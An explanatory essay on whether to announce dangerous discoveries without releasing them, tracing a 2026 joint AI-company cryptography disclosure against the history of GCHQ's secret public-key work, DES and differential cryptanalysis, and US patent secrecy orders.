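# Announcing dangerous AI capabilities without releasing them, and what the history of cryptographic secrecy shows

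## What an announcement gives away and what withholding protects

On 5 December 2026, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each of them had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first, and they urged a faster move to newer cryptography that does not share the weaknesses.

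An announcement without release is a public statement that a capability or result exists, made while the model, method or code stays private. AI companies have made such announcements since 2019, about whole models as well as single discoveries. Cryptographers have faced the same choice since the 1970s, usually over a new cipher or a way to break an old one, and the outcomes of many of those cases are now on record. The announcer wants defenders to act before attackers can, but both groups read the announcement. How much it helps attackers depends on what it discloses and how close they already were to the result.

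### Ciphers, keys and attacks

A cipher uses a key, in practice a long secret number, to turn a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. In a symmetric cipher, the sender and the recipient share one key. Public-key cryptography solves the problem that two strangers on the internet have no shared key to start from. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user, and keeps a matching private key that decrypts it. Digital signatures use a similar technique, in which a user signs a document with the private key and anyone can check the signature with the public one.

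All this depends on mathematical operations that are easy to do and hard to undo, as the National Academies' *Introduction to Encryption* (2022) explains. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. RSA, a public-key system from 1977, relies on that difficulty. A hash function is a related tool that uses no key. It reduces a document of any length to a short fingerprint, and finding a second document with the same fingerprint would take an impractical amount of computing.

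NIST, the US standards agency, defines cryptanalysis as defeating cryptographic protection without initially knowing the key. The simplest attack is to try every key. Against a 128-bit key, a billion computers that each tried a billion keys a second would need 10.8 trillion years, so cryptanalysts look for shortcuts. They measure a cipher's strength by the running time of the best known attack. By that measure, a 2048-bit RSA key is only about as strong as a 112-bit symmetric key, because RSA's mathematical structure allows shortcuts that a good symmetric cipher does not.

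People estimate the security of common ciphers from the best known attacks, because nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard. Their confidence comes from skilled people having tried in public for years to break these ciphers and failed. If someone finds a better attack and keeps it private, everyone else continues to rely on an estimate of security that is too high.

Cryptographers have had to revise such estimates before. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the elliptic-curve systems that many websites and cryptocurrencies use. Post-quantum cryptography, which includes the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, relies on different mathematics that should resist such machines.

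In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that a system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys and designers should assume everything else is public. He also draws a broader lesson from Kerckhoffs's rules, that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

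Strictly, the principle concerns the design of defences and doesn't settle whether to publish an attack, but the broader lesson is relevant to that decision. An owner can replace a lost key, but once a company loses control of a secret attack, the only remedy is to replace the broken cipher wherever people use it. Withholding the attack can give people time to do that, but it seems unwise to rely on secrecy for longer.

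### What listeners learn

An announcement can disclose that an attack is possible, which system it breaks, the general approach that led to it, the computing resources it needs, and finally the working method. Speakers can disclose some of these and withhold others. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, by a Google team (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), gives the resources needed for a quantum attack but withholds the circuits that would carry it out. It offers instead a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it. The team thought the resource figures worth publishing because people who overestimate them may put off their defences. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed less in December, but they said the post-quantum standards were unaffected, which lets a reader narrow the search a little.

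The usual terms for the harm that such disclosures can do come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). A data hazard is the risk from spreading particular details, such as the genome of a deadly germ or the plans for a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard is the risk from spreading a general idea, even without the details. The thought of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and demonstrating that the bomb works can make others more likely to try to build one. An attention hazard is the risk from drawing attention to particular ideas, even ones that are already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and anyone who points out the most potent ones shortens the search.

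Withholding the working method limits only the data hazard. The news that an attack exists still carries an idea hazard, a hint about the approach makes it worse, and naming the target adds an attention hazard. In cryptanalysis these remaining hazards could be large. A researcher deciding whether to spend a year on an old problem doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and an announcement removes that doubt without revealing any of the proof. But the announcement could also make very little difference, if the competent outsiders were already working on the problem or if there are none. Bostrom's categories can't determine which is the case, because he meant them as a catalogue and expressly left aside how common or serious each harm is.

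In his account, saying nothing is also risky, because an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may infer that it is worth having and put more effort into finding it. A company runs that risk if it tries to keep a discovery quiet while hundreds of engineers hurry to replace one particular cipher.

### How long withholding has to last

The mathematician Michele Mosca offered a simple test of whether defenders have enough time. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, was writing about quantum attacks, but the test applies to any attack. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the migration time (the years that defenders need to replace the system), and *z* the years until the attack exists. There is trouble if

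*x* + *y* > *z*.

If switching to a new cipher takes *y* years and messages must stay secret for *x* years, the last message sent under the old cipher must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. Suppose a hospital needs five years to switch and must protect its records for ten, but the old cipher will be broken in twelve. The last records sent under the old cipher will become readable three years too early if someone has recorded and kept the encrypted traffic. Intelligence agencies do keep such traffic. In the late 1970s, American and British codebreakers in the Venona project were still working on Soviet messages from the early 1940s.

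For most signatures *x* is close to zero, because a forger has to deceive someone who still accepts the old system. The test is then whether migration finishes before the attack arrives.

An announcement can change both *y* and *z*. It may bring the attack closer by prompting rivals, and it may also get defenders to start sooner or work faster. The second effect could matter a good deal, because people have been slow to replace broken algorithms. In 2004, researchers demonstrated a collision in the hash function MD5, meaning two inputs with the same fingerprint. In 2010, part of Microsoft's certificate system still used MD5, and the makers of the Flame malware exploited the weakness to forge a signing certificate. Researchers published a weakness in SHA-1, another hash function, in 2005 and demonstrated a collision in 2017, but the National Academies noted in 2022 that it was still widely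 used. They blame backward compatibility, because users have little reason to upgrade as long as the old algorithm keeps working.

An example with invented figures shows how these times interact. A company finds an attack on a widely used cipher in month 0. Each defender needs 24 months to replace the cipher once they start. Hostile rivals would find the attack in month 36 on their own, in month 12 if the company announces that it exists, and in month 1 if the company publishes it in full. Exposure is the number of months in which rivals have the attack and defenders have not finished replacing the cipher.

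| The company's choice | Rivals have the attack | Migration ends | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | month 36 | month 60 at the earliest | 24 months or more |
| Private warning: defenders who get it | month 36 | month 24 | none |
| Private warning: everyone else | month 36 | month 60 at the earliest | 24 months or more |
| Announcement without the method | month 12 | month 24 | 12 months |
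| Full publication | month 1 | month 24 | 23 months |

The figure of 24 months under silence is a minimum because it is based on the assumption that defenders notice the attack as soon as rivals have it. Rivals who use the attack carefully could go unnoticed for years.

The drop from 36 months to 12 changes the amount of exposure, but it can't make silence better than announcement. That ranking depends on the assumption about when defenders start. Defenders who hear nothing start only when rivals already have the attack, so they are exposed for the full 24 months, however long the rivals' search took. Defenders who hear an announcement and act on it get a head start as long as the rivals' search.

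Suppose the cipher's users were already replacing it for some other reason and would finish in month 30 without any warning. Silence then leaves no exposure, while an announcement leaves 12 months even if it prompts them to finish in month 24. Or suppose instead that they don't believe the announcement. If they hesitate for 11 months, they finish in month 35, with 23 months of exposure, as many as under full publication. If they wait until rivals strike in month 12, they face at least the 24 months of exposure they would face under silence, and it starts two years earlier.

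In the table, private warning has the best result for the defenders who receive it, so its value depends on how many do. If the company can reach half of the defenders, the average exposure is 12 months, the same as after an announcement. If an announcement helped rivals so much that they needed only six months to find the attack, privately warning a quarter of the defenders would be enough to match the announcement's average exposure. These figures assume that the warning does not leak. If a leak led rivals to the attack in month 12, even the warned defenders would be exposed for a year.

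The count of months also leaves out recorded messages. Migration cannot protect a message that an adversary has already copied, so an announcement can only do harm in this case, by letting somebody read the message in month 12 instead of month 36. A company that cares mostly about old secrets therefore has more reason to keep quiet than one that worries about forged signatures.

### Why listeners may not believe it

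Defenders who hesitate may be acting reasonably. Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker gives up no more by sending it falsely than truthfully. Cheap talk can still inform people when speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, a passenger who shouts that there is a cyclist ahead has no reason to lie to the driver. Cheap talk is much less informative when the speaker benefits from being believed and the listener can't check the claim. A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who was bluffing.

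An AI company that describes its model as dangerous also describes it as powerful, and can profit from doing so. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming for potentially record-breaking stock market listings. But they also had to persuade governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk, and talk of danger may bring in regulators or frighten investors instead of impressing them. Because such claims can hurt the company making them, they are more credible than ordinary boasting. How much more credible depends on how regulators usually react.

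A company sends a better signal when it spends money acting on its own warning. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of plan. The move would cost them money, but it is weaker evidence than it could be, because both companies intended to make it eventually and quantum computers gave them a separate reason to.

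Checking the claim is the more direct remedy, but some claims are much easier to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that a full attack that runs in a few hours is very easy to verify, because the finder can send over the code and anyone can see whether it recovers keys. An attack that only speeds up the search for a key may still take too long to run to completion. A machine-checked proof helps in that case, but a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem matches the finder's claim.

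Both of those checks require the finder to disclose something. If the company had a full attack, a sceptic could instead generate a fresh key and challenge the company to recover it, which would test the claim and reveal little about the method. A slight speed-up can't be tested this way, so the finder of a less dramatic discovery may have to disclose more before outsiders believe it.

### Secret weapons

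States have had the same difficulty with secret military capabilities. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long develop a theory of when states reveal them. They start from the observation that a tank still works after the enemy learns of it, but a hidden way to disable the enemy's missiles may not, because the enemy can repair the flaw it exploits. Concealing such a capability deters nobody, while demonstrating it helps the adversary find a countermeasure. A state can also claim to have the capability without showing anything, which is the closest match to an announcement without release, but Green and Long expect adversaries not to believe it.

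Most scholars had concluded that states would nearly always conceal their clandestine military capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, disagree, at least for long peacetime rivalries. They expect a state to be more willing to reveal a capability when it has others that could do the same job, and when it doubts that the adversary can respond effectively. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021), Long arranged these two variables in a grid. A state can freely reveal a capability if it has many others and the adversary would need years to repair the weakness it exploits. It will guard a capability most closely if it has no substitute and the adversary could easily repair the weakness. The two mixed cases are harder to predict. Software flaws tend to be easy to repair, since a few lines of code may be enough.

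Their main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines, had few other ways to get comparable warning of a major war, and expected the Soviets to fix the problem if they learned of it. It kept the capability secret until a spy ring in the US Navy, led by John Walker, revealed it to the Soviets. They then built longer-range missiles and kept the submarines close to home, where Soviet forces could protect them. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered part of their advantage and had come to believe that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines. Admirals began to discuss the capability openly before Congress, and a former official told the two authors that the aim was to convince the Soviets they could not catch up.

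Long thinks this worked fairly well. But the evidence is one case study, and it is hard to say what Soviet planners would have done if the admirals had kept quiet. The case does show a country changing its policy on a single capability as its estimate of the adversary's response changed.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked and apparently fed them misleading information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, generalizes from this case and advises disclosing the capability, withholding the technical data, and not treating concealing and revealing as an either/or choice.

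The theory needs adjusting before it fits a company that finds a flaw in everyone's cryptography. A navy that hunts submarines loses when its adversary fixes the weakness it exploits, so it can reveal a capability more safely if the fix would be slow. The company wants the flaw fixed, and a slow fix gives a rival more months to rediscover the attack and use it. An intelligence agency that reads foreign messages and also protects its own government's has both concerns. The role of uniqueness in the theory needs less adjustment, because keeping a flaw secret protects little if others are about to find it, whatever the finder wanted to do with it.

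### Who is listening

The submarine case has essentially one audience, the Soviet leadership. A public announcement by an AI company has at least four, and the company must use the same words for all of them. Competitors learn that a line of research is productive, and they may give up, as the Americans hoped the Soviets would, or spend more on it. Attackers may benefit from any idea hazards or attention hazards in the wording. Regulators may order a migration or restrict a model, and they can ask to see the evidence privately first. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, after AI companies disclosed discoveries to US agencies, the agencies issued their own public warning on 2 December, three days before the companies' joint statement.

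The fourth audience is the people who judge the speaker's credibility: independent cryptographers, journalists, investors, and the engineers who have to decide whether to start replacing anything. Most of them are not shown the evidence privately. The details that would persuade them would often help an attacker too. If the alarm is false, they will probably remember it when the next announcement comes.

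## Discoveries kept secret by intelligence agencies, 1970 to 1994

In the early 1970s, intelligence agencies normally announced nothing when they made a discovery in cryptography. Two discoveries from those years show how long a result can stay secret under that policy, because outsiders later rediscovered them and the original finders eventually acknowledged having been first. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was the first to invent public-key cryptography, and IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) both knew of a powerful attack on ciphers. The British kept completely silent, whereas the Americans let slip a few hints.

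### Non-secret encryption at GCHQ

In the 1960s, the armed forces struggled to manage the huge quantities of secret keys that their communications needed. James Ellis, who worked for the part of GCHQ that supplied the government's codes, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that two people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about protecting phone calls. In that scheme, the recipient adds noise to the line while the sender talks, then subtracts it, which is easy for the person who made the noise, so the sender needs no key. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether a recipient could take part in ordinary encryption in a similar way, and he proved in a few minutes that it was possible.

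Ellis's report of January 1970 showed only that such a system could exist. He imagined enormous lookup tables. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in one table and gives the sender the result, *x*. The sender uses a second table to combine *x* with the message, and the recipient recovers the message with *k* and a third table. Even an eavesdropper with copies of all the tables cannot work back from *x* to *k* if the tables are large and random enough. Nobody could build tables of that size, so GCHQ needed mathematics that behaved like them. Ellis considered his own number theory too weak and left the search to others.

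Clifford Cocks found a suitable method, essentially RSA, in November 1973. In RSA, the recipient secretly chooses two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with an exponent, here 3. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret power, 7, which gives 27,512,614,111. Dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

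The secret power is 7 because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can find the 7, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long. In Cocks's version, the product, 33, also serves as the exponent, so the sender would compute 4³³, which happens to leave a remainder of 31 after division by 33 as well.

Ellis's colleague Malcolm Williamson came up with a different method a couple of months after Cocks, and later with a simpler one for agreeing on a key. Two people publicly settle on a base *x* and a modulus *q*. One chooses a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *x*ᵃ is divided by *q*, while the other chooses *b* and sends the remainder for *x*ᵇ. Each then raises what they received to their own secret power and takes the remainder again. Both end up with the remainder for *x*ᵃᵇ, which they can use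 as a key. Williamson didn't write up this simpler method until August 1976.

By then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford had presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June. In November they published the same key exchange as Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed with RSA in April 1977. According to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government profile, Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work.

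GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while public researchers took only ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA. Diffie and Hellman had published an idea without a practical way to encrypt messages, and the idea was enough to get other people looking for one. Bostrom expects an idea hazard to work this way, although here the result was useful. This single comparison is weak evidence, though, because any number of people can work on a published problem, and Ellis does not record how many at GCHQ tried.

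### What GCHQ got for its silence

Ellis argues generally for secrecy because cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. An agency that reads other countries' messages also has a reason not to give them a better way of distributing keys, and GCHQ may have kept its method from them for a few years. But Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that GCHQ hesitated to use the method because it was unsure the method was foolproof. If so, Britain's own forces gained little from it in the meantime.

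After 1977 the method was public, and for another twenty years the secrecy hid only that GCHQ had discovered it first. Meanwhile, the MIT researchers patented RSA and Americans got the credit. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) notes that GCHQ released Ellis's history in December 1997, a few days after his death.

The late claim rested on GCHQ's own files, and not everyone accepted it without question. An online copy of Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, points readers to Ross Anderson's questions about whether the claim is true. Diffie accepted it, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ later published two of Ellis's 1970 papers, as The Aperiodical reported when the agency's director gave a speech at MIT.

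### The 56-bit key

The American case began when the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the forerunner of NIST, publicly asked in 1973 and again in 1974 for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted one that grew out of its work on cash machines, and the NSA helped evaluate it. NBS published the algorithm in 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Anyone could read how it worked, but critics thought its key was too short and wanted to know why IBM had designed it that way.

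A DES key has 56 bits, which allows about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a chip could test one key every microsecond, so a million chips could test every key in about 20 hours. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) reports Diffie and Hellman's estimates as $20 million for the machine and $5,000 for each key it found, which implies about 4,000 keys over its working life. Each additional bit doubles the work, so with a 64-bit key the same machine would have needed seven months for a full search, and each key would have cost more than a million dollars.

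Others thought the machine far less practical. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records the argument at a meeting NBS held in September 1976. An earlier workshop had estimated that the machine would cost at least $72 million and be finished in 1990. Walter Tuchman of IBM thought $200 million more likely and did not believe anyone would build it. Hellman countered that the time a computer needed for a calculation fell by a factor of ten every five years. He was right to worry about the safety margin, since Wiener (1994), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, designed a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average.

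### The unexplained tables

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. In each round, the cipher puts one half of the block through a scrambling function and combines the result with the other half by XOR, which gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. The halves then swap places. Inside the function, the cipher expands the 32-bit half to 48 bits by repeating some of its bits, XORs these with 48 bits of the key, and feeds the result to eight S-boxes, which are fixed tables that replace six bits with four. A fixed permutation then shuffles the output bits.

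Everything in DES except the S-boxes is linear, so without them an attacker could recover the key by solving simple equations. A flaw in the S-boxes could therefore ruin the whole cipher. At the workshop, a participant from Bell Labs said that they did not look random. Tuchman agreed and said that IBM had selected them to make the cipher stronger. While seeking approval to export DES, IBM had learned that it had unintentionally used classified design principles. The NSA had asked the company not to reveal those principles or discuss the attacks it had tried.

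John Scantlin, whose company planned to use DES for large transfers of money, feared that the tables concealed a trap door, a deliberate weakness known only to its makers. He said his company grew more uneasy as it studied them. Robert Morris of Bell Labs expected well-designed tables to be better than random ones, but the secrecy shocked him too. Most participants accepted IBM's explanation, and the consensus was that NBS should adopt the standard.

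Scantlin's suspicion was reasonable given what he could see. Tables built to resist a secret attack and tables built to contain a secret weakness would both look non-random, and the designers would decline to explain either. The NSA could have wanted both, since it protects American messages and reads foreign ones. IBM would have given the same assurances in either case, so they didn't help distinguish the two. Testing helped only a little. Kaliski, Rivest and Sherman (1988) found DES free of certain gross algebraic weaknesses, but anyone planting a flaw would have avoided the kinds that outsiders knew how to look for.

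The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the affair and allegations that the NSA had put pressure on academic cryptographers. Its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a reduced key was sufficient and had indirectly assisted in developing the S-boxes. It also found that the agency had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made all the pertinent decisions. This was reassuring about the S-boxes, but the full study stayed classified, so the public could not check the findings. The finding about the key partly supported Hellman, who had told the workshop that the NSA set its length.

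### Following differences through the rounds

The tables protected DES against differential cryptanalysis, which IBM's team called the "T attack". The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages under the same unknown key. The messages in each pair differ in bits the attacker chose, and the attacker follows that difference, rather than the messages themselves, through the cipher's rounds.

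Following the messages would be hopeless because unknown key bits enter at every round. The difference is much easier to follow. If the two messages have reached the values *A* and *B*, and the cipher XORs both with key bits *K*, then

(*A* ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*B* ⊕ *K*) = *A* ⊕ *B*.

The key cancels out of the difference, and the expansion and permutation only copy or move the differing bits to known positions, so the attacker can predict exactly which difference will enter each S-box.

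The output difference of an S-box is less certain, but some differences are much more likely than others. If two inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, eight of the sixteen possible output differences never occur, while 0010 occurs for a quarter of all such pairs. The attacker joins likely steps into a path through the cipher and multiplies their probabilities.

The path that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir used against DES repeats every two rounds. In one round, the two inputs to the scrambling function are identical, so the outputs are too. In the next, the inputs differ at three neighbouring S-boxes, but all three must still produce equal outputs, which happens about once in 234 tries. A 13-round path requires this six times, so about one pair in 160 trillion will follow it.

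A pair that follows the path reveals part of the key. Biham and Shamir (1991), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, demonstrate this on a version of DES with only three rounds. Suppose the message bits arriving at the first S-box in the last round are 000001 and 110101, and the output difference is 1101. Only eight of the 64 possible values for the six key bits used there could have produced that difference. Another pair shortens the list further. On longer versions, many pairs leave the path, and the attacker often can't tell which. But every pair that follows the path includes the true value among its candidates, while the other pairs produce candidates more or less at random, so with enough pairs the true value comes up most often.

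This method broke eight rounds of DES in under two minutes on a personal computer. It was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, but slower for the full 16. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*, Biham and Shamir (1993) presented a faster attack on all 16 rounds, which needs 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, compared with 2⁵⁵ trial encryptions for trying every key.

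A direct comparison suggests a 256-fold saving, but Coppersmith (1994) calls it misleading in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, pointed out that someone trying every key can use their own computers, while Biham and Shamir's attacker has to make the target encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text. That would take over four years at a million blocks a second, so the short key remained the more practical weakness.

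### What IBM had known

Biham and Shamir also tried altering DES, and almost every change made it weaker. Putting the same eight S-boxes in a different order could reduce the number of chosen messages needed to break it from 2⁴⁷ to about 2³⁸. Random S-boxes, which some people at the 1976 workshop had asked for, made the cipher very easy to break.

Coppersmith explained that his team had known the attack by 1974 and had written design rules against it. One rule was that, for any input difference, no output difference could occur in more than a quarter of the pairs. Another required inputs that differed in one bit to give outputs that differed in at least two, which spread the difference to more S-boxes and made any path less likely. The team had also foreseen the path through three neighbouring S-boxes and arranged the tables to make it as unlikely as they could.

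IBM kept its design rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many ciphers and reduced the United States' lead over other countries. But the team's knowledge had limits. Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis, which was new when Coppersmith wrote, needs less text than the earlier attack, and the attacker doesn't have to choose that text. One of IBM's rules gave some protection against linear cryptanalysis, but Coppersmith did not recall the team using a stronger rule that would have given more.

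### How long the secrets lasted

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Rediscovery time | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | 1997 |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | 1997 |
| Key exchange | Williamson, by August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | at least 3 months | 1997 |
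| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, from 1990 | about 16 years | about 1992, in detail 1994 |

These times are measured to publication, so the outsiders had the results somewhat earlier. Biham and Shamir began their work in 1988. The sample probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because it cannot include discoveries that nobody has repeated or admitted.

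The attack stayed secret longest, even though outsiders had more information about it. From 1976 they knew that the tables in DES followed classified rules, and Hellman's group worked out several of those rules that year by studying the tables, but outsiders still did not find the attack. One reason may be that IBM had already strengthened DES against it, so the method worked poorly on the cipher they were studying. Biham and Shamir say that another cipher, the Japanese company NTT's FEAL, prompted the first version of their attack. Bert den Boer had used some of the same ideas against FEAL in 1988. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES without revealing the technique, and the following year Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on FEAL. The timing alone can't show whether Shamir's demonstration helped Murphy.

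IBM already knew the NSA's secret much earlier. Tuchman told the workshop that IBM had derived its rules independently and only then learned that some were classified. If that is right, IBM was the first to rediscover them, and they stayed secret because IBM agreed not to reveal them.

That agreement harmed other cipher designers. FEAL's designers published it in the late 1980s without knowing of an attack that IBM had understood for more than a decade. Biham and Shamir used the attack to break FEAL's eight-round version with about 128 chosen messages, and they also broke several other ciphers and hash functions. If anyone relied on these, the NSA could have known how to attack them years before their users did.

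DES became the most widely used civilian cipher despite the distrust, which mainly damaged the NSA's reputation. A better reputation would have helped the agency in 1993, when the government asked the public to accept a secret cipher in the Clipper chip. Coppersmith wrote his 1994 paper partly to dispel the trap-door theory, but Biham and Shamir had already provided better evidence against it, because they had no stake in the design and anyone could repeat their work. They asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, and they report that he refused to say.

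## Patent secrecy orders and review before publication, 1977 to 1989

GCHQ could order its staff to keep quiet, and IBM agreed to keep quiet when the NSA asked. University researchers were harder to silence. More of them began to work on cryptography after Diffie and Hellman's 1976 papers, without security clearances or defence contracts, and no law gave the NSA a general power to stop them from publishing.

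The first attempt to discourage them was a letter from Joseph Meyer to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in July 1977. The professional society was about to hold a symposium with several papers on the new encryption methods. Meyer warned that presenting them might expose the authors and the society to prosecution under arms export law, which covered cryptography. He gave only his home address, but Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that he worked for the NSA.

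The IEEE went ahead with the presentations, and the government took no action. Faculty advisers presented some of the papers in place of their graduate students to ensure legal backing from the universities. Hellman's students Stephen Pohlig and Ralph Merkle were two of the researchers at the centre of the affair. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later found that Meyer had written his letter on his own initiative. It still thought the federal rules were bad for research because they were too vague for anyone to be sure what they prohibited.

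### How a secrecy order works

Patent law gave the government more control. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to use an invention for a limited time in exchange for publishing it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (35 U.S.C. 181 to 188), the government can suspend this exchange by withholding the patent and ordering the invention kept secret. Congress had passed similar laws in 1917, 1940 and 1942, during war or in anticipation of it, and the 1951 Act made the power permanent. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, is the fullest account of how officials used that power.

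When an inventor files a patent application, Patent Office staff with security clearances compare it with lists of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply. If the government has a property interest in the invention, perhaps because one of its employees made it, the agency concerned can get a secrecy order by stating that disclosure *might* harm national security. If the government has no such interest, the office shows any worrying application to the defence agencies, and one of them must state that disclosure *would* harm national security. Either way, the Commissioner of Patents must then issue the order. The Act assigns the judgment to the head of the agency, but the committee found that agency heads had delegated it far down the ranks.

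In fiscal year 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications and showed 4,829 of them to the defence agencies, which asked for 243 secrecy orders. Of those, 200 were for applications, mostly from the government and its contractors, that already carried security markings when they arrived, and the other 43 were for unmarked applications. Agencies have an incentive to decide quickly, because an inventor who hears nothing for six months may file abroad.

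A secrecy order forbids the inventor to disclose the invention to anyone who doesn't already know of it, and the patent office withholds the patent. Wilful disclosure can bring a fine of $10,000, two years in prison, or both. Giving up the application doesn't end the order. An order lasts for a year, but the sponsoring agency can renew it as often as it likes. During a declared national emergency, orders stayed in force without renewal. President Truman declared one in December 1950, and its legal effect on secrecy orders lasted until March 1979. In 1980 the NSA was still sponsoring orders on one application from 1933 and two from 1936.

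An inventor can petition against a secrecy order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Between 1958 and 1980 only three appeals reached the secretary, and each order ended before the secretary ruled. Inventors can also claim compensation from the agency for the government's use of the invention and for damage the order caused them, and can sue if they think the offer is too low. The Defense Department knew of 29 such claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested, and it had rejected ten of them.

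Part of the difficulty is proving a loss. The defence agencies argued that an inventor who could only have sold to the government lost nothing if the government chose not to buy. An inventor who hoped for private customers had to estimate the market value of an invention no customer could see. Large companies did better. In 1961 the telephone company ITT settled a claim over a wartime radar invention for $1 million and further licence fees, although that sum also covered use of the patent after the secrecy ended.

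Secrecy orders are meant for what Bostrom would call data hazards. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer told Congress that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's new hull paint and they would not be able to copy it in a reasonable time. He argued that the patent application still deserved a secrecy order because it explained how to make the paint. The Navy could therefore let people know that the paint existed and worked. This reasoning is less convincing for a cipher, because both buyers and attackers may need to study the algorithm before they can judge the product.

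### The current numbers

According to the Federal Register (2025), the commissioner must still issue a secrecy order when an agency head considers disclosure harmful. The table gives the number of orders for each fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. The figures up to 2024 come from the Patent Office, via the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Rescinded | In force at year's end | New orders on private inventors |
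|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |
| 2025 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 18 |

The 2025 row comes from two less official sources. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an online analysis evidently updated since, gives the totals, and *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives the figure for private inventors. Both give the same number of orders in force, which matches the official total for 2024 plus the changes during 2025.

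New secrecy orders are rare. The Patent Office's director, Squires (2026), told Congress that the office received about 475,000 applications in fiscal year 2025, or some 4,700 for each new order. But agencies end old orders so slowly that the number in force keeps growing. That number was down to about 3,500 in 1980, the first full year in which no war or national emergency automatically prolonged the orders, and it now exceeds the 6,149 in force at the end of 1958.

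The Navy and the Air Force sponsored most of the new orders in 2024. The NSA sponsored two, after none in the previous four years, so cryptography probably accounts for very little of the increase. The agencies don't publish their criteria (Federation of American Scientists, 2018), which makes it hard to say more. The totals also don't show whether any particular order was justified or what harm it did, as the Federation of American Scientists (2013) stressed. In 2013, the Federation knew of no case in which an inventor had challenged an order in court on free-speech grounds.

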